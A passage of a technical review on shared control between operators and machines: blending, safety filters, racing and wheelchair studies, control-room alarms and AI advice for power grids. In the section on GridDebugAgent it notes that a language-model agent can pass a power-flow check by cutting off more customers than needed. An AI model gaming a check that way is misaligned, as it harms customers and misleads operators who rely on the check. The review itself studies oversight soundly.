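All four rows have the same D of 0.21, so by the paper's measure they change the operator's behaviour equally, but they would feel very different to the operator. With b = 0.58, the robot departs from about one command in five. With b = 0.1, it departs from almost half, often replacing a careful command with a riskier one. A small D means that the robot's behaviour resembles the operator's on average, but the robot can still depart from many individual commands.

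The machine also takes more risks as its weight increases. The program looks for the smallest change, so it stops as soon as the joint risk reaches 0.21 and leaves no margin for an operator who is more reckless than the model. A designer who wants the limit to hold for every operator has to assume that the operator always commands the riskier action. The machine must then always take the careful one, and b can be at most 0.29. Using the operator model therefore doubles the weight the operator can have, but the guarantee depends on the model being right.

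### The wheelchair experiment

The five participants in the wheelchair study steered across a simulated grid to an exit while a robotic vacuum cleaner moved around at random. Jansen and colleagues describe the results for one participant on an eight-by-eight grid, which gives the model 2,304 states. The specification required a probability of at least 0.7 that the wheelchair would reach the exit without a collision. Jansen and colleagues gave the operator a low weight in states where the operator's strategy was likely to lead to a crash.

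| Strategy | Probability of safe arrival |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0.546 |
| Machine alone | 0.906 |
| Blended | 0.747 |

Blending met the requirement, but the requirement was so low that one blended journey in four still fails, compared with about one in eleven for the machine alone. That failure rate may be acceptable in a simulation if it lets someone steer their own wheelchair, but it is hardly acceptable in a room with real obstacles. A designer who needs safe arrival to be more likely has to raise the required probability, which leaves less room for the operator's choices.

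The same participant steered again with the blended controller, which mostly corrected deliberately bad commands. When Jansen and colleagues simulated the blended strategy, the wheelchair avoided a crash in roughly 70 per cent of runs. The simulation used the same operator model as the synthesis, so it confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the model describes the person.

The computation took 14 seconds for this grid and about four minutes for a twelve-by-twelve grid. Adding a second moving obstacle to the smaller grid raised the number of states to about 83,000, and the program ran out of memory.

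### If the operator behaves differently

The guarantee of 0.747 holds if the operator chooses actions with exactly the modelled probabilities. It exceeds the required 0.7 by only 0.047. The calculation behind the 265-sample requirement allows an error of 0.1 in the operator's own success rate, about twice that margin.

Blending reduces the effect of modelling errors, because the joint strategy multiplies any error in the operator's probabilities by b. But small errors add up over a journey. If b is 0.5 everywhere and the real person chooses differently from the modelled one in 5 per cent of moves, the robot's action differs in 2.5 per cent of moves. The shortest route from corner to corner takes 14 moves, so at least one move differs in about 30 per cent of journeys. If all of those journeys turned from successes into failures, the probability of safe arrival would fall from 0.747 to about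 0.45. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because one unexpected move rarely causes failure, but the method doesn't calculate it.

The errors may also all be in the same direction, for instance if the person steers less carefully because the wheelchair corrects dangerous commands. A strategy that allows for everything in the operator model, like that of Hajnorouzi and colleagues, is less affected by such a change in behaviour but tends to require more intervention.

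### The 2019 method

Cubuktepe and colleagues replaced the greedy repair with a method that finds the smallest possible change. They describe a strategy by how often it uses each action. Let n(s, a) be the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. The probability of the action is then n(s, a) divided by the total for all actions in that state. In these variables, the requirement on safe arrival is linear. The limit on the change becomes

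|n(s, a) − H(s, a) × N(s)| ≤ D × N(s),

where N(s) is the total for state s. This still multiplies two unknowns, D and N(s), but it becomes linear once D has a fixed value. The algorithm therefore tries D = 0.5 and checks whether a solution exists. If so, it tries 0.25, and if not, 0.75, and it continues to halve the interval. Problems with this structure are called *quasiconvex*. In the worked example, the values 0.5 and 0.25 succeed, 0.125 and 0.1875 fail, and the search closes in on 0.209. Ten rounds are enough to find D to within 0.001.

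For the same wheelchair grid and a participant with the same success rate of 0.546, the largest change fell from 0.15 with the greedy method to 0.03. (The 2016 paper gives 0.27 for its blended strategy.) Changing each decision by at most 0.03 was enough to raise the probability of safe arrival from 0.546 to at least 0.7, because the corrections accumulate over the journey. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with 40,000 states, the largest change fell from 0.37 to 0.05, though the computation took 28 minutes instead of 15.

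The new program doesn't contain b, the operator's weight. It finds the joint strategy, and the designer then calculates the machine's strategy from the blending formula. This works only if b is low enough, because a blended strategy takes each action with probability at least b × H(s, a), whatever the machine does. In the worked example, a weight of 0.6 would require the machine to take the riskier action with a negative probability. If the joint strategy rules out an action that the operator sometimes takes in a given state, b has to be zero there, so the operator has no control in that state. A small D therefore doesn't ensure that the operator can have a large weight.

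The second test case was a drone that had to patrol three regions in order while avoiding enemy aircraft and restricted zones. Three participants flew it in a simulator from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The model had 15,625 states. The operator's strategy succeeded about half the time. To raise the probability of success to 0.7, the new method changed the strategy by at most 0.038, compared with 0.418 for the greedy method. To reach 0.9, the new method's largest change was 0.093, while the greedy method found no solution within an hour.

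Deadlines had a much larger effect. With a required probability of 0.9, the largest change was 0.10 when the drone could take an average of 80 time steps to reach the next region, and 0.60 when it could take only 20. When time is short, the machine has to choose the route itself in at least some states, where little of the operator's strategy remains.

### Steering a robot that has its own task

In the wheelchair and drone studies, the machine has no task apart from helping the operator. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (2018) gives the robot a task of its own and lets the operator steer it away from its plan at any time. The robot's command is

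u = u_r + κ × u_h,

where u_r is the machine's command, u_h is the operator's, and κ is a factor between 0 and 1. The commands are physical quantities such as speeds. Unlike in linear blending, the machine's command always counts in full. The operator's command counts in full in open space and fades to nothing near places that the robot must not enter.

Ahlberg and Dimarogonas, in *Mixed-Initiative Control Synthesis*, use the same rule and give a formula for κ. If the operator's influence starts to fade 2 m from a forbidden area and ends at 1 m, κ is 0.94 at 1.75 m, 0.5 at 1.5 m and 0.06 at 1.25 m. κ changes smoothly, so the operator doesn't lose control abruptly.

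This rule keeps the robot out of forbidden areas whatever the operator's input, and it needs no model of the operator. Close to such an area, only the machine's command remains, so combining the two commands can't cause a crash there. For this to work, the machine's controller must steer away from the area, and the robot must be able to turn or stop within the distance allowed. The rule covers only forbidden areas that the robot has data on.

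The 2018 paper makes the stronger claim that the robot completes its whole *hard* task, the part it must never violate, whatever the operator inputs. That can't be right for tasks such as "visit room 2 again and again". In open space, where κ is 1, an operator who always pushes back with equal strength can hold the robot still forever. Completing such tasks also requires the operator to let go eventually.

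The robot also has a *soft* task, which it may violate for a penalty. A parameter β weights the soft task against a shorter route, and the robot learns β from the operator's steering. In a simulated office of 100 by 45 m, the robot had to deliver objects and stay out of one room, and its soft task was to avoid one corridor. It began with β = 30 and took a long way round. The operator then drove it through the corridor, β fell to about 16, and the robot's new plan used the shortcut. When the operator later steered towards the forbidden room, κ fell almost to zero and the robot kept to its plan.

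In a test in an office at KTH in Stockholm, an operator steered a real robot on one 78-second detour, and the robot then added two more rooms to its patrol. Learning from so little steering saves the operator effort, but the robot can't tell a lasting preference from a one-off choice. An operator who steers it down a corridor once to avoid a spill elsewhere may teach it to use that corridor every day.

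Ahlberg and Dimarogonas extended the approach to an operator with a separate task, such as visiting several places by certain deadlines, which the robot has to infer. The robot assumes that the operator stops steering once the task is complete, so it infers that the last place the operator steered it into is a goal, adds that goal to its plan and repeats the process on the next run. An operator with k goals therefore has to intervene in at most k runs. In the simulated example, the robot learned three of four goals in three runs and passed through the fourth anyway because its own task included it.

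The inferred deadlines were less reliable, because the robot uses the time when the operator happened to arrive. It recorded a deadline of 16 time units for a place that the operator had to reach by time 15, so a later plan could bring the robot there too late and still count as correct. The operator also can't delete a goal by steering, so an accidental detour stays in the plan. Gitelson and colleagues avoid this problem by not estimating the person's task.

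*HECTOR* (2026) extends temporal tasks with human supervision to fleets of robots, and notes that most earlier work on such tasks left out interaction with operators while the robots were running.

### Blending with learned controllers

Recent robots often act on the output of a neural network, for which no small MDP exists. *SAPS* (2026) blends the operator's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It uses only the model's final commands, so it doesn't need access to the network's internals or a guess at what the operator wants. The options for weighting the two sets of commands include a complete takeover, an equal blend and a weight based on how well they agree. An equal blend steers into the pillar when the operator and the model prefer different routes.

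*BlenDAgger* (2026) uses blending while a person corrects a robot that learns by imitation. The operator's command gets more weight when the two commands point in different directions, when the current situation is unlike the robot's training data, or when the operator pushes hard on the controls. At the pillar, this would shift control to the operator as soon as the two commands disagreed. However, the method smooths the weight over time so that the operator can react to the change. A weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 passes through the range from 1/6 to 5/6, where the blended command leads to a crash. Whether the vehicle hits the pillar depends on how quickly the weight rises compared with how quickly the vehicle approaches.

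Other researchers have gone back to switching. In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) criticised both blending and common switching rules for lacking theoretical guarantees, and modelled the transfer of authority as a game between the operator and the machine. Their newer version, *Flip-Team* (2026), gives both players the same goal and lets the operator override the machine at random. For linear systems with quadratic costs, formulas give the best moments to switch, and the computation doesn't depend on the plant's continuous state. These strategies minimise the team's expected cost, but they don't guarantee a limit on the probability of a crash, so a designer who needs one has to prove it separately.

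## Filtering the operator's commands for safety

A safety filter leaves the operator in control and changes a command only when the command would lead towards danger. Unlike the wheelchair method of Jansen and colleagues, it needs no model of the operator, because it checks each command as it arrives. The designer still needs either a model of the plant or a great deal of recorded experience with it to work out which commands are dangerous.

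### The safe set

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that an action that breaks no rule now can still bring the system to a state from which failure is unavoidable, so a filter has to check more than a command's immediate effect. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall, will hit the wall whatever the driver does if it can brake at no more than 6 m/s², because it needs 33 m to stop.

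Filters therefore work with the *safe set*, which contains every state from which some sequence of commands keeps the system out of failure for ever. To compute it, the designer defines a margin g(x) that is negative in failed states. For the car, this is the distance to the wall. The *safety value function* V(x) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have, starting from state x, if every command from now on is the best possible. It satisfies

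V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

where f(x, u) is the state that command u leads to. The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero. For the car, V is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, which is about 7 m when the wall is 40 m away and −3 m when it is 30 m away.

A computer can solve this equation on a grid of states if the system has only a few variables. Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, put the limit at about six continuous variables. Six variables with 100 grid points each already give a trillion states.

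### Stopping at the edge or slowing down before it

Once V is known, the simplest filter does nothing until the system reaches the edge of the safe set. Then it replaces the operator's command with the one that has the best V. This *last-moment filter* gives the operator the most freedom, but its corrections are abrupt.

A *control barrier function* instead limits how fast the margin may shrink. Suppose a machine x metres from a wall can stop at once, so that V is simply x, and in each step the operator commands a move of u metres. A barrier rule might be

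x − u ≥ 0.8x,

which means that at least 80 per cent of the distance must remain after each step. An operator 10 m away who commands 5 m is allowed 2 m. If they keep commanding 5 m, the next moves are 1.6 m and 1.28 m, and the distance after n steps is 10 × 0.8ⁿ, which never reaches zero. An operator who moves in steps of half a metre notices nothing until the wall is 2.5 m away.

The smooth approach is slower, taking 11 steps to get within a metre of the wall, compared with two under a last-moment filter. If the rule required only half the distance to remain after each step, the original 5 m command would pass unchanged.

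*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the general theory, including for machines whose actuators have limits. A barrier function is valid only if, in every safe state, the actuators can carry out at least one command that satisfies the rule. For a car, distance to the wall doesn't work as a barrier function on its own. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, the hardest braking still uses up 17 m in the next second, so no command leaves the required 80 per cent of the distance. V avoids this problem because it already allows for braking.

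Oh and colleagues define the last-moment filter as a test of the current state, which lets the operator's command through if V(x) is positive. A machine 3 m from the wall passes this test, but a command of 5 m then takes it through the wall. A safer version tests the state that the command leads to, so here it would require x − u ≥ 0. The difference hardly matters when the steps are small.

*Physical AI* (2026) lists other conditions for a working filter, including sufficiently recent estimates of the plant's state and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. The wall example shows why recent estimates matter. In the table, the operator starts at 10 m and commands 5 m in every step, while the filter calculates the limit from either a current or an outdated distance.

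| Age of the distance reading | Last-moment rule, x − u ≥ 0 | Barrier rule, x − u ≥ 0.8x |
|---|---|---|
| Current | stops at the wall after 2 steps | never reaches the wall |
| One step old | goes through the wall in step 3 | never reaches the wall |
| Two steps old | goes through the wall in step 3 | goes through the wall in step 7 |

The barrier rule tolerates more delay, but with readings two steps old it fails too, although every individual check was passed.

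### Staying close to the driver's command

Oh and colleagues designed a filter for racing drivers, who spend much of their time near the edge of the safe set and dislike abrupt corrections. It uses a second function, Q(x, u), which is the smallest future margin if the driver gives command u now and every later command is the best possible. In each step the filter chooses the command nearest the driver's for which

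Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x),

where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. In the wall example, Q is x − u, and γ = 0.8 gives the barrier rule above. With γ = 0, the filter accepts any command that keeps the system in the safe set.

Inside the safe set, the problem always has a solution, because the best command has Q = V, and V is at least γV. The paper's proof wrongly extends this to all states. If V is −1 and γ is 0.7, the rule requires a Q of at least −0.7, but the best command has Q = −1. A car that has left the safe set, for instance because another car swerved, therefore needs a separate rule, such as always applying the best command.

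The advantage of Q is that the filter needs no equations for the car. An ordinary barrier filter has to predict where each command will lead, whereas Q already contains the answer. The team learned Q from the racing simulator Assetto Corsa by reinforcement learning, treating the simulator as a black box:

1. A program drives the car and records, for each step, the state, the command, the margin and the next state. The state is a list of 133 numbers, such as speed, tyre slip and the curvature of the track ahead. The margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller.
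2. One neural network learns to predict Q. Its target for each recorded step is roughly the smaller of the margin observed and the network's own prediction for the next state.
3. Another network learns to choose the command with the highest Q. It becomes the fallback driver.

After a crash, the simulator puts the car back on the track at a standstill, where there is little to learn about danger. So before recording began, the team had a program accelerate the car and then often gave it random or deliberately bad commands, such as full throttle before a corner. Training took 12.8 million steps and more than three weeks, mainly because the simulator runs only in real time.

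The finished filter tests 2,000 commands on the straight line between the driver's command and the fallback driver's, and takes the one nearest the driver's that passes. It therefore blends the two commands, always giving the driver's the largest weight that passes the check. The check is meant to catch cases where blending two safe commands would cause a crash. When the team tried searching all possible commands, the results were not safe enough, because the search could pick commands for which the learned Q was wrong.

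The team set γ to 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. In later tests with a computer driver, a higher γ made the ride smoother but changed the driver's commands more. At 30 updates a second, γ = 0.7 still lets the margin shrink very fast. If it shrinks at a steady rate, the filter intervenes only when the margin would otherwise run out within about a ninth of a second. The filter therefore softens corrections but gives the driver no time to respond to them.

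### The racing study

Oh and colleagues tested the filter with 83 people on a simulated Silverstone circuit, with a steering wheel, pedals and one opponent to overtake. Each person drove for 5 minutes without help, 10 minutes in one of three conditions, and then 5 more minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the smooth filter, 29 had a last-moment filter and 25 had no filter. All of them knew they might receive AI assistance in that session. Both filters used the same learned Q, so comparing them isolates the effect of how they intervene. Arrows on the screen showed each correction.

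| Measure | Smooth filter against no filter | Smooth filter against last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | significantly less often | no significant difference |
| Collisions | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Feeling of control | no significant difference | significantly stronger |
| Smoothness of the drive | no significant difference | significantly better |
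| Satisfaction | significantly higher | significantly higher |

With the smooth filter, the total number of crashes and track exits was close to zero, significantly lower than without a filter. The smooth filter intervened more often than the last-moment one (30.3 per cent of the session against 19.7 per cent) but changed the commands less, by an average of 0.184 against 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. If these averages include the time without interventions, as the study's plots do, the average change during an intervention was about 0.6 with the smooth filter and 1.5 with the last-moment one. People apparently mind a few large corrections more than many small ones.

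The study concludes that the smooth filter doesn't compromise the driver's sense of control compared with driving unaided. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other results, because the unassisted group gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, and a difference that isn't statistically significant among 54 people may still be real.

All participants had been told to expect an assistant, so even those without one rated its performance. The smooth filter scored significantly higher for trustworthiness and competence than this non-existent assistant, but the last-moment filter did not.

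There were also signs of over-reliance, as Bainbridge would have predicted. In the final session, lap times got worse in both groups that had just lost their filter, while the unassisted group continued to improve. However, the differences were not statistically significant, and ten minutes is a short time in which to become dependent on a filter.

### Why a learned value function gives no proof

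If V and Q are exact, the rule keeps the car in the safe set indefinitely. The learned versions are approximations, so the filter can accept an unsafe command. For example, if the network estimates the margin at 1 m when it is really −1 m, the filter accepts a command that makes a crash unavoidable. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that any guarantee depends on the learned function being valid. They mention statistical tests and model-based verification as ways to check this, but did not carry out either.

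Part of the error comes from the training method, which discounts the future by a factor of 0.992 per step to make learning stable. At 30 steps a second, a danger four seconds away has only about a third of its full weight. Discounting can only raise V, so even a perfectly trained network would rate some states as safe where failure is unavoidable.

The safe set also depends on what other drivers may do. The team treated the opponent as part of the environment, not as an adversary. An adversary could swerve into the car at any moment, so a filter that guarded against one would never let two cars race side by side. Overtaking is possible only because the filter assumes that opponents behave much as they did in training.

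The remaining evidence is empirical. The 29 people with the smooth filter drove for 290 minutes in total. Even with no failures, this would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that failures happen less than about once every 97 minutes. The drives also covered only one track, one type of car and ideal weather. They are good evidence that the filter helps drivers who would otherwise leave the track often, but they provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

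### Checking a robot arm after blending

When software blends the operator's commands with the machine's, a filter can check the result. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) did this for a remotely operated robot arm in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. The operator and an automatic grasp planner each propose a position for the robot's hand, and the software averages the two. BarrierIK then calculates joint angles that bring the hand as close as possible to this position, subject to a barrier rule on the distance between the arm and each obstacle. Applying the rule at this stage protects the elbow as well as the hand.

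Guler and colleagues compared BarrierIK with a version that ignores obstacles and one that adds a penalty for getting close to them. Following the command precisely can outweigh a penalty, whereas BarrierIK treats the distance from obstacles as a fixed requirement. In simulation, each version followed the same preset path 40 times through a narrow shelf and 40 times among slowly moving obstacles.

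| Average number of collisions | Ignores obstacles | Penalty | BarrierIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 44.1 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Moving obstacles | 13.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

BarrierIK collided surprisingly often for a method that forbids collisions. The shelf path was designed to cut through the edges of the frame, so following it exactly meant a collision. BarrierIK also moves in discrete steps, checks the rule only approximately, and ignores how fast an obstacle is moving. Guler and colleagues report that its collisions were shorter and shallower than those with the penalty. However, the joints moved more jerkily.

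In a virtual-reality test, ten people picked up three cubes among obstacles and put them in a basket, using each version with and without blending. About 80 per cent of attempts succeeded in most conditions. Blending without BarrierIK tended to increase collisions. There were fewer collisions with BarrierIK, and fewest when it was used without blending, so the safety benefit came from the filter and not from the automatic help. Participants were split between preferring no assistance and preferring blending with BarrierIK. The abstract reports higher perceived safety and trust with the filter, but with only ten people, the combined ratings showed no statistically significant difference between any two versions.

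A filter can't fully correct a bad blend of the operator's and the machine's commands. If the operator steers toward one side of a pillar and the machine toward the other, the barrier rule prevents a crash, but the vehicle may stop in front of the pillar, and someone still has to choose a side. Guler and colleagues describe their method as short-sighted in this sense because it considers only the next step.

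### Leaving the operator free within a computed set

The filters described so far protect only against collisions and similar failures. *Reachability-based Human-in-the-Loop Control with Uncertain Specifications*, by Gao, Jiang and colleagues, presents a *guiding controller* that also protects the operator's ability to finish a task. The controller, developed at KTH in Stockholm, starts from several possible tasks written in temporal logic. In the paper's example, a remote operator can park a small car in either of two spaces, but must stay in the car park and avoid the obstacles.

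For each task, the software works backwards from the goal to find all states from which the car can still complete it despite any disturbance within a fixed limit. It computes the set of commands that keep the car within those states from its current state. If the operator's command is in at least one task's set, the controller passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the controller replaces it with a nearby command from one of the sets. To choose between sets, it divides the distance from the operator's command to each set by the estimated probability that the operator wants that task, so the controller may choose a likely task even if its nearest command is further away.

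The controller updates these probabilities from the operator's commands and the size of each set. In the one reported test, the probabilities swung between 1.2 and 2.6 seconds because the sizes of the sets changed a lot. The probability of the second space then rose as the car passed the first. After 4.6 seconds the first space was out of reach, and the controller helped the operator into the second without a collision.

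Gao and colleagues prove that if all the tasks are feasible at the start, at least one remains feasible whatever the operator does. They also say this guarantees that the operator will park, which doesn't follow. An operator who keeps the car still in open space never makes parking impossible, so the controller doesn't intervene and the car never parks. The proof also covers only the model. In the printed equations, the command is a velocity in any direction, so the model car, unlike a real one, can stop instantly and slide sideways.

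### Who should have the last word

In their 2014 work on hand-overs, Li and colleagues reject filters. They consider it unsafe for a controller to override a person, especially since "it is hard to fully model the environment". In their design, the operator's command always replaces the machine's. Builders of filters reply that a filter intervenes only near the edge of the safe set, where a wrong command could be fatal.

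This reply addresses how often a filter intervenes, but not whether the boundary at which it intervenes is in the right place. The racing filter receives data only on the nearest opponent, and it treats leaving the track as a failure, like a collision. If a driver swerves onto the grass to avoid a second car, the filter could steer them back towards it. The parking controller would stop an operator from leaving the car park, even to make way for an ambulance, because every task on its list forbids leaving. In such cases Li and colleagues are right, because the operator has information that the model lacks.

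Their own design has the opposite weakness. If a confused driver steers towards a wall that the car has measured correctly, the car follows the command. The design also relies on a model of the environment to determine when the car requests help. Giving the operator final control therefore still leaves the car exposed to modelling errors, and it removes protection against the operator's errors.

Whether a filter helps depends on how often it and the operator each make mistakes. Suppose a filter intervenes only at the estimated edge of the safe set, and faulty sensor data makes it intervene needlessly once in 1,000 hours. It helps a novice who would leave the safe set once an hour, because 1,000 of every 1,001 interventions are justified. With an expert who would leave it only once in 10,000 hours, ten of every eleven interventions are mistaken, so the same filter mostly gets in the way.

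The consequences of a needless correction matter too. A wheelchair that stops in front of a clear doorway is a nuisance, but on the Boeing 737 MAX, automatic corrections based on faulty sensor data led to fatal crashes. A filter's corrections should be final where the limit is physical and well measured, the operator has too little time to judge, and a mistaken correction does little harm. The operator should be able to overrule the filter when they can see things that the sensors can't detect and have time to act on them.

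Some designs share final authority between the operator and the filter. On Boeing's 777, the controls get heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls harder can go beyond it. The extra force needed stops careless commands and lets deliberate ones through, though a panicking pilot may also pull hard.

In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) use the filter to limit the machine's assistance instead of the pilot's commands. The filter always has a permissible command, because switching the assistance off always satisfies the rules. One rule keeps the pilot's workload, calculated from how far and how fast they move the controls, within bounds. The software derives these bounds from a simulation of the same flight without assistance, because faulty assistance could distort bounds derived from the assisted flight. Another rule keeps the aircraft close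 to that simulated flight.

The filter was tested only in simulations of an F-16, and it assumes a well-trained pilot who could fly the aircraft stably without assistance. If the pilot is heading for the ground, the filter keeps the aircraft close to that path and may block the assistance that would have saved it.

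## Adding AI advice to control rooms

Process plants and power grids have used safety filters for decades. A plant's interlocks act when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the operator has commanded. In a boiler, a low-water interlock cuts off the burner before the tubes run dry. On a power grid, protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. AI advice therefore mostly concerns slower decisions, which designers have so far left to operators.

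### How operators work now

In normal operation, plant operators mostly adjust setpoints. Grid operators tell power stations how much to generate and decide which lines to switch, while automatic controls correct the frequency from second to second. The grid operators also use software that regularly simulates the loss of each line or generator, and they rearrange the grid if losing any one of them would overload the rest.

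When a measurement leaves its normal range, an alarm gives the operator a chance to act before an interlock does. An interlock usually makes the plant safe, but it may shut production down for hours, and restarting has its own hazards. During an upset, operators often switch some control loops to manual, because engineers tuned the controllers for normal conditions.

*Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, states that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Other alarms can reduce that time. If a boiler alarm sounds at a water level of 45 per cent, the level falls by one point a minute and an interlock shuts the boiler down at 40 per cent, the operator has five minutes to respond. If five other alarms must be handled first and each takes a minute, the operator gets to this one just as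 the boiler shuts down.

### Alarm rates and alarm floods

The best-known guide to alarm management is *Alarm Systems* (Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, EEMUA), now in its fourth edition (2024). The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the alarm rates EEMUA recommends for a single operator with actual rates in industry.

| | EEMUA recommends | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
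|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Average per 10 minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Peak per 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
| Alarms standing at any time | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The actual averages don't quite match, since 2,000 alarms a day is about 14 every ten minutes, not 8, but both are far above the recommendation. Priorities had also lost much of their meaning, because 35 per cent of alarms had high priority, while EEMUA recommends 5 per cent.

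The recommended average is achievable. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) examined 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third met the recommended average and another quarter had one to two alarms per ten minutes. *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from the control-system maker Emerson, gives looser typical targets of up to 288 alarms a day, an average of two per ten minutes.

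Peak alarm rates matter more than average rates, because operators need alarms most during an upset. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, which draws on EEMUA and the American standard ISA-18.2, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*. The flood lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Emerson's target is less than 1 per cent of the time in flood, or about 14 minutes a day.

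The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed a much worse flood of alarms. An electrical storm had upset the plant that morning. A valve then stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up until it overflowed into the flare system. About five hours after the storm, a pipe failed, and some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. According to HSE's investigation, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

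Missing alarms can be just as dangerous. In August 2003, the alarm software of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, failed without warning. For more than an hour, its operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy, while one line after another failed. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. AI software that hides alarms it classifies as unimportant could mislead operators in the same way.

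### What changes when a model recommends an action

Engineers write alarm responses in advance and can review them without time pressure. A model trained on data produces its recommendation on the spot, so the operator may be the first person to see it, possibly during an upset. The potential benefit is large, because a good model could trace hundreds of alarms to one cause. At Milford Haven, it might have detected that more liquid was entering part of the plant than leaving it. But a model that relied on the valve signal would have repeated the control system's error, and a language model could have given a fluent explanation for the mistake.

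Models that predict faults can also add to the flood of alarms. A model that checks 200 machines every ten minutes makes 28,800 checks a day. If it wrongly reports a fault in 1 per cent of them, it raises 288 false warnings a day, twice EEMUA's recommended total for all alarms. If one machine a day develops a fault and the model detects 90 per cent of these faults, only about one warning in 320 is correct. To keep false warnings to 14 a day, the model must wrongly report a fault in no more than 0.05 per cent of checks.

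*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises plant owners to compare false positives with how often real faults occur. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes.

### Who carries out the recommendation

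*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, a language model that repairs faults in a simulated power grid. It checks the network for lines loaded above 100 per cent, voltages more than 5 per cent from their nominal value, and cases where the power-flow calculation finds no solution. It then proposes a correction, such as adjusting a generator, switching a line or cutting off some customers. It applies the correction itself, recalculates the power flows and repeats the process until no violation remains or it has made 50 attempts.

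The power-flow calculation is a strong check because it doesn't depend on the language model's reasoning. But it measures only whether the network is within its limits, so an agent can pass by disconnecting more customers than necessary unless the designer also penalises this. Acting first and checking afterwards is harmless only in a simulation, so on a real grid the agent would have to work on a simulated copy of it and show the operator the final list of actions.

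Two other grid systems come closer to this arrangement. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), Grid-Agent tests its corrections in an isolated environment, where a second agent validates them and the software can undo them. GAIA advises human dispatchers, who make the final decisions. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a set of test problems for grid agents, has a mode in which some actions need a person's approval. It scores agents in this mode by the same rules as agents working alone, so researchers could use it to measure whether approval improves results.

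Some chemical plants already let a learned controller act directly. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR used one to run part of a distillation column for 35 days. It adjusted valves that experienced operators had previously set by hand. The plant adopted the controller permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa reported about 40 per cent lower steam consumption than under manual control. The saving is good evidence of efficiency, but a 35-day trial is too short to reveal rare faults, so the interlocks remain essential.

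Advice on maintenance carries less risk, because nobody has to act on it within minutes. CISA's guidance gives a hypothetical example in which a model reads a generator's sensor data and predicts failures 30 days ahead, and the maintenance staff decide what to repair. The plant would judge the model by whether downtime falls by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. Because the model can only read data from the plant, a mistake cannot directly move a valve, though it can lead to a needless or missed repair.

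### Whether people catch wrong advice

An operator's approval protects the plant only if the operator notices bad recommendations. Most experiments on this were done outside control rooms. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students watch simulated aircraft gauges. Half the students also had a computer that pointed out events and advised what to do. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer could be wrong. When the computer failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the computer gave wrong advice, students with the computer followed it about two thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

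Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a simulated process plant, which is closer to a control room. An assistant diagnosed faults for 24 participants and eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. The software recorded which measurements each person looked at before accepting the advice. People who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked less than the others. Participants who had seen the assistant fail during training checked more, which suggests that plants should include wrong recommendations in simulator exercises.

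Professional experience helps less than one might hope. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often they chose the correct category.

| Radiologists' experience | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
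| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Plant operators might do better than radiologists reading mammograms, since they have independent instruments and can see how the plant responds to an action. They might do worse because, unlike radiologists, they may have to work while alarms sound every few seconds. Experiments with working operators, realistic upsets and deliberately wrong advice would settle this better than results from other professions.

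### Checking a proposal by simulation

Software can reject some bad proposals before the operator sees them. For example, two parallel power lines might each be rated for 100 MW and carry 60 MW. If the model recommends disconnecting one to correct a voltage, a simulation shows that the other would have to carry 120 MW, and the software discards the proposal. If each line carried only 45 MW, the remaining line would carry 90 MW and the proposal would pass this check. But a fault on that line would then cut off the whole supply, so the software also has to simulate the next failure.

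A check like this can stop more errors than the operator's vigilance. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the operator catches 35 per cent of those, as in the student experiment, 13 wrong actions go ahead without a check. If software first removes 18 of the 20, at most 2 go ahead, even if the operator approves everything unread. However, the remaining errors are likely to be the hardest to catch. A faulty sensor, for instance, can send the same false reading to the model, the simulation and the operator's display.

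### Checking a language model's plan by reachability

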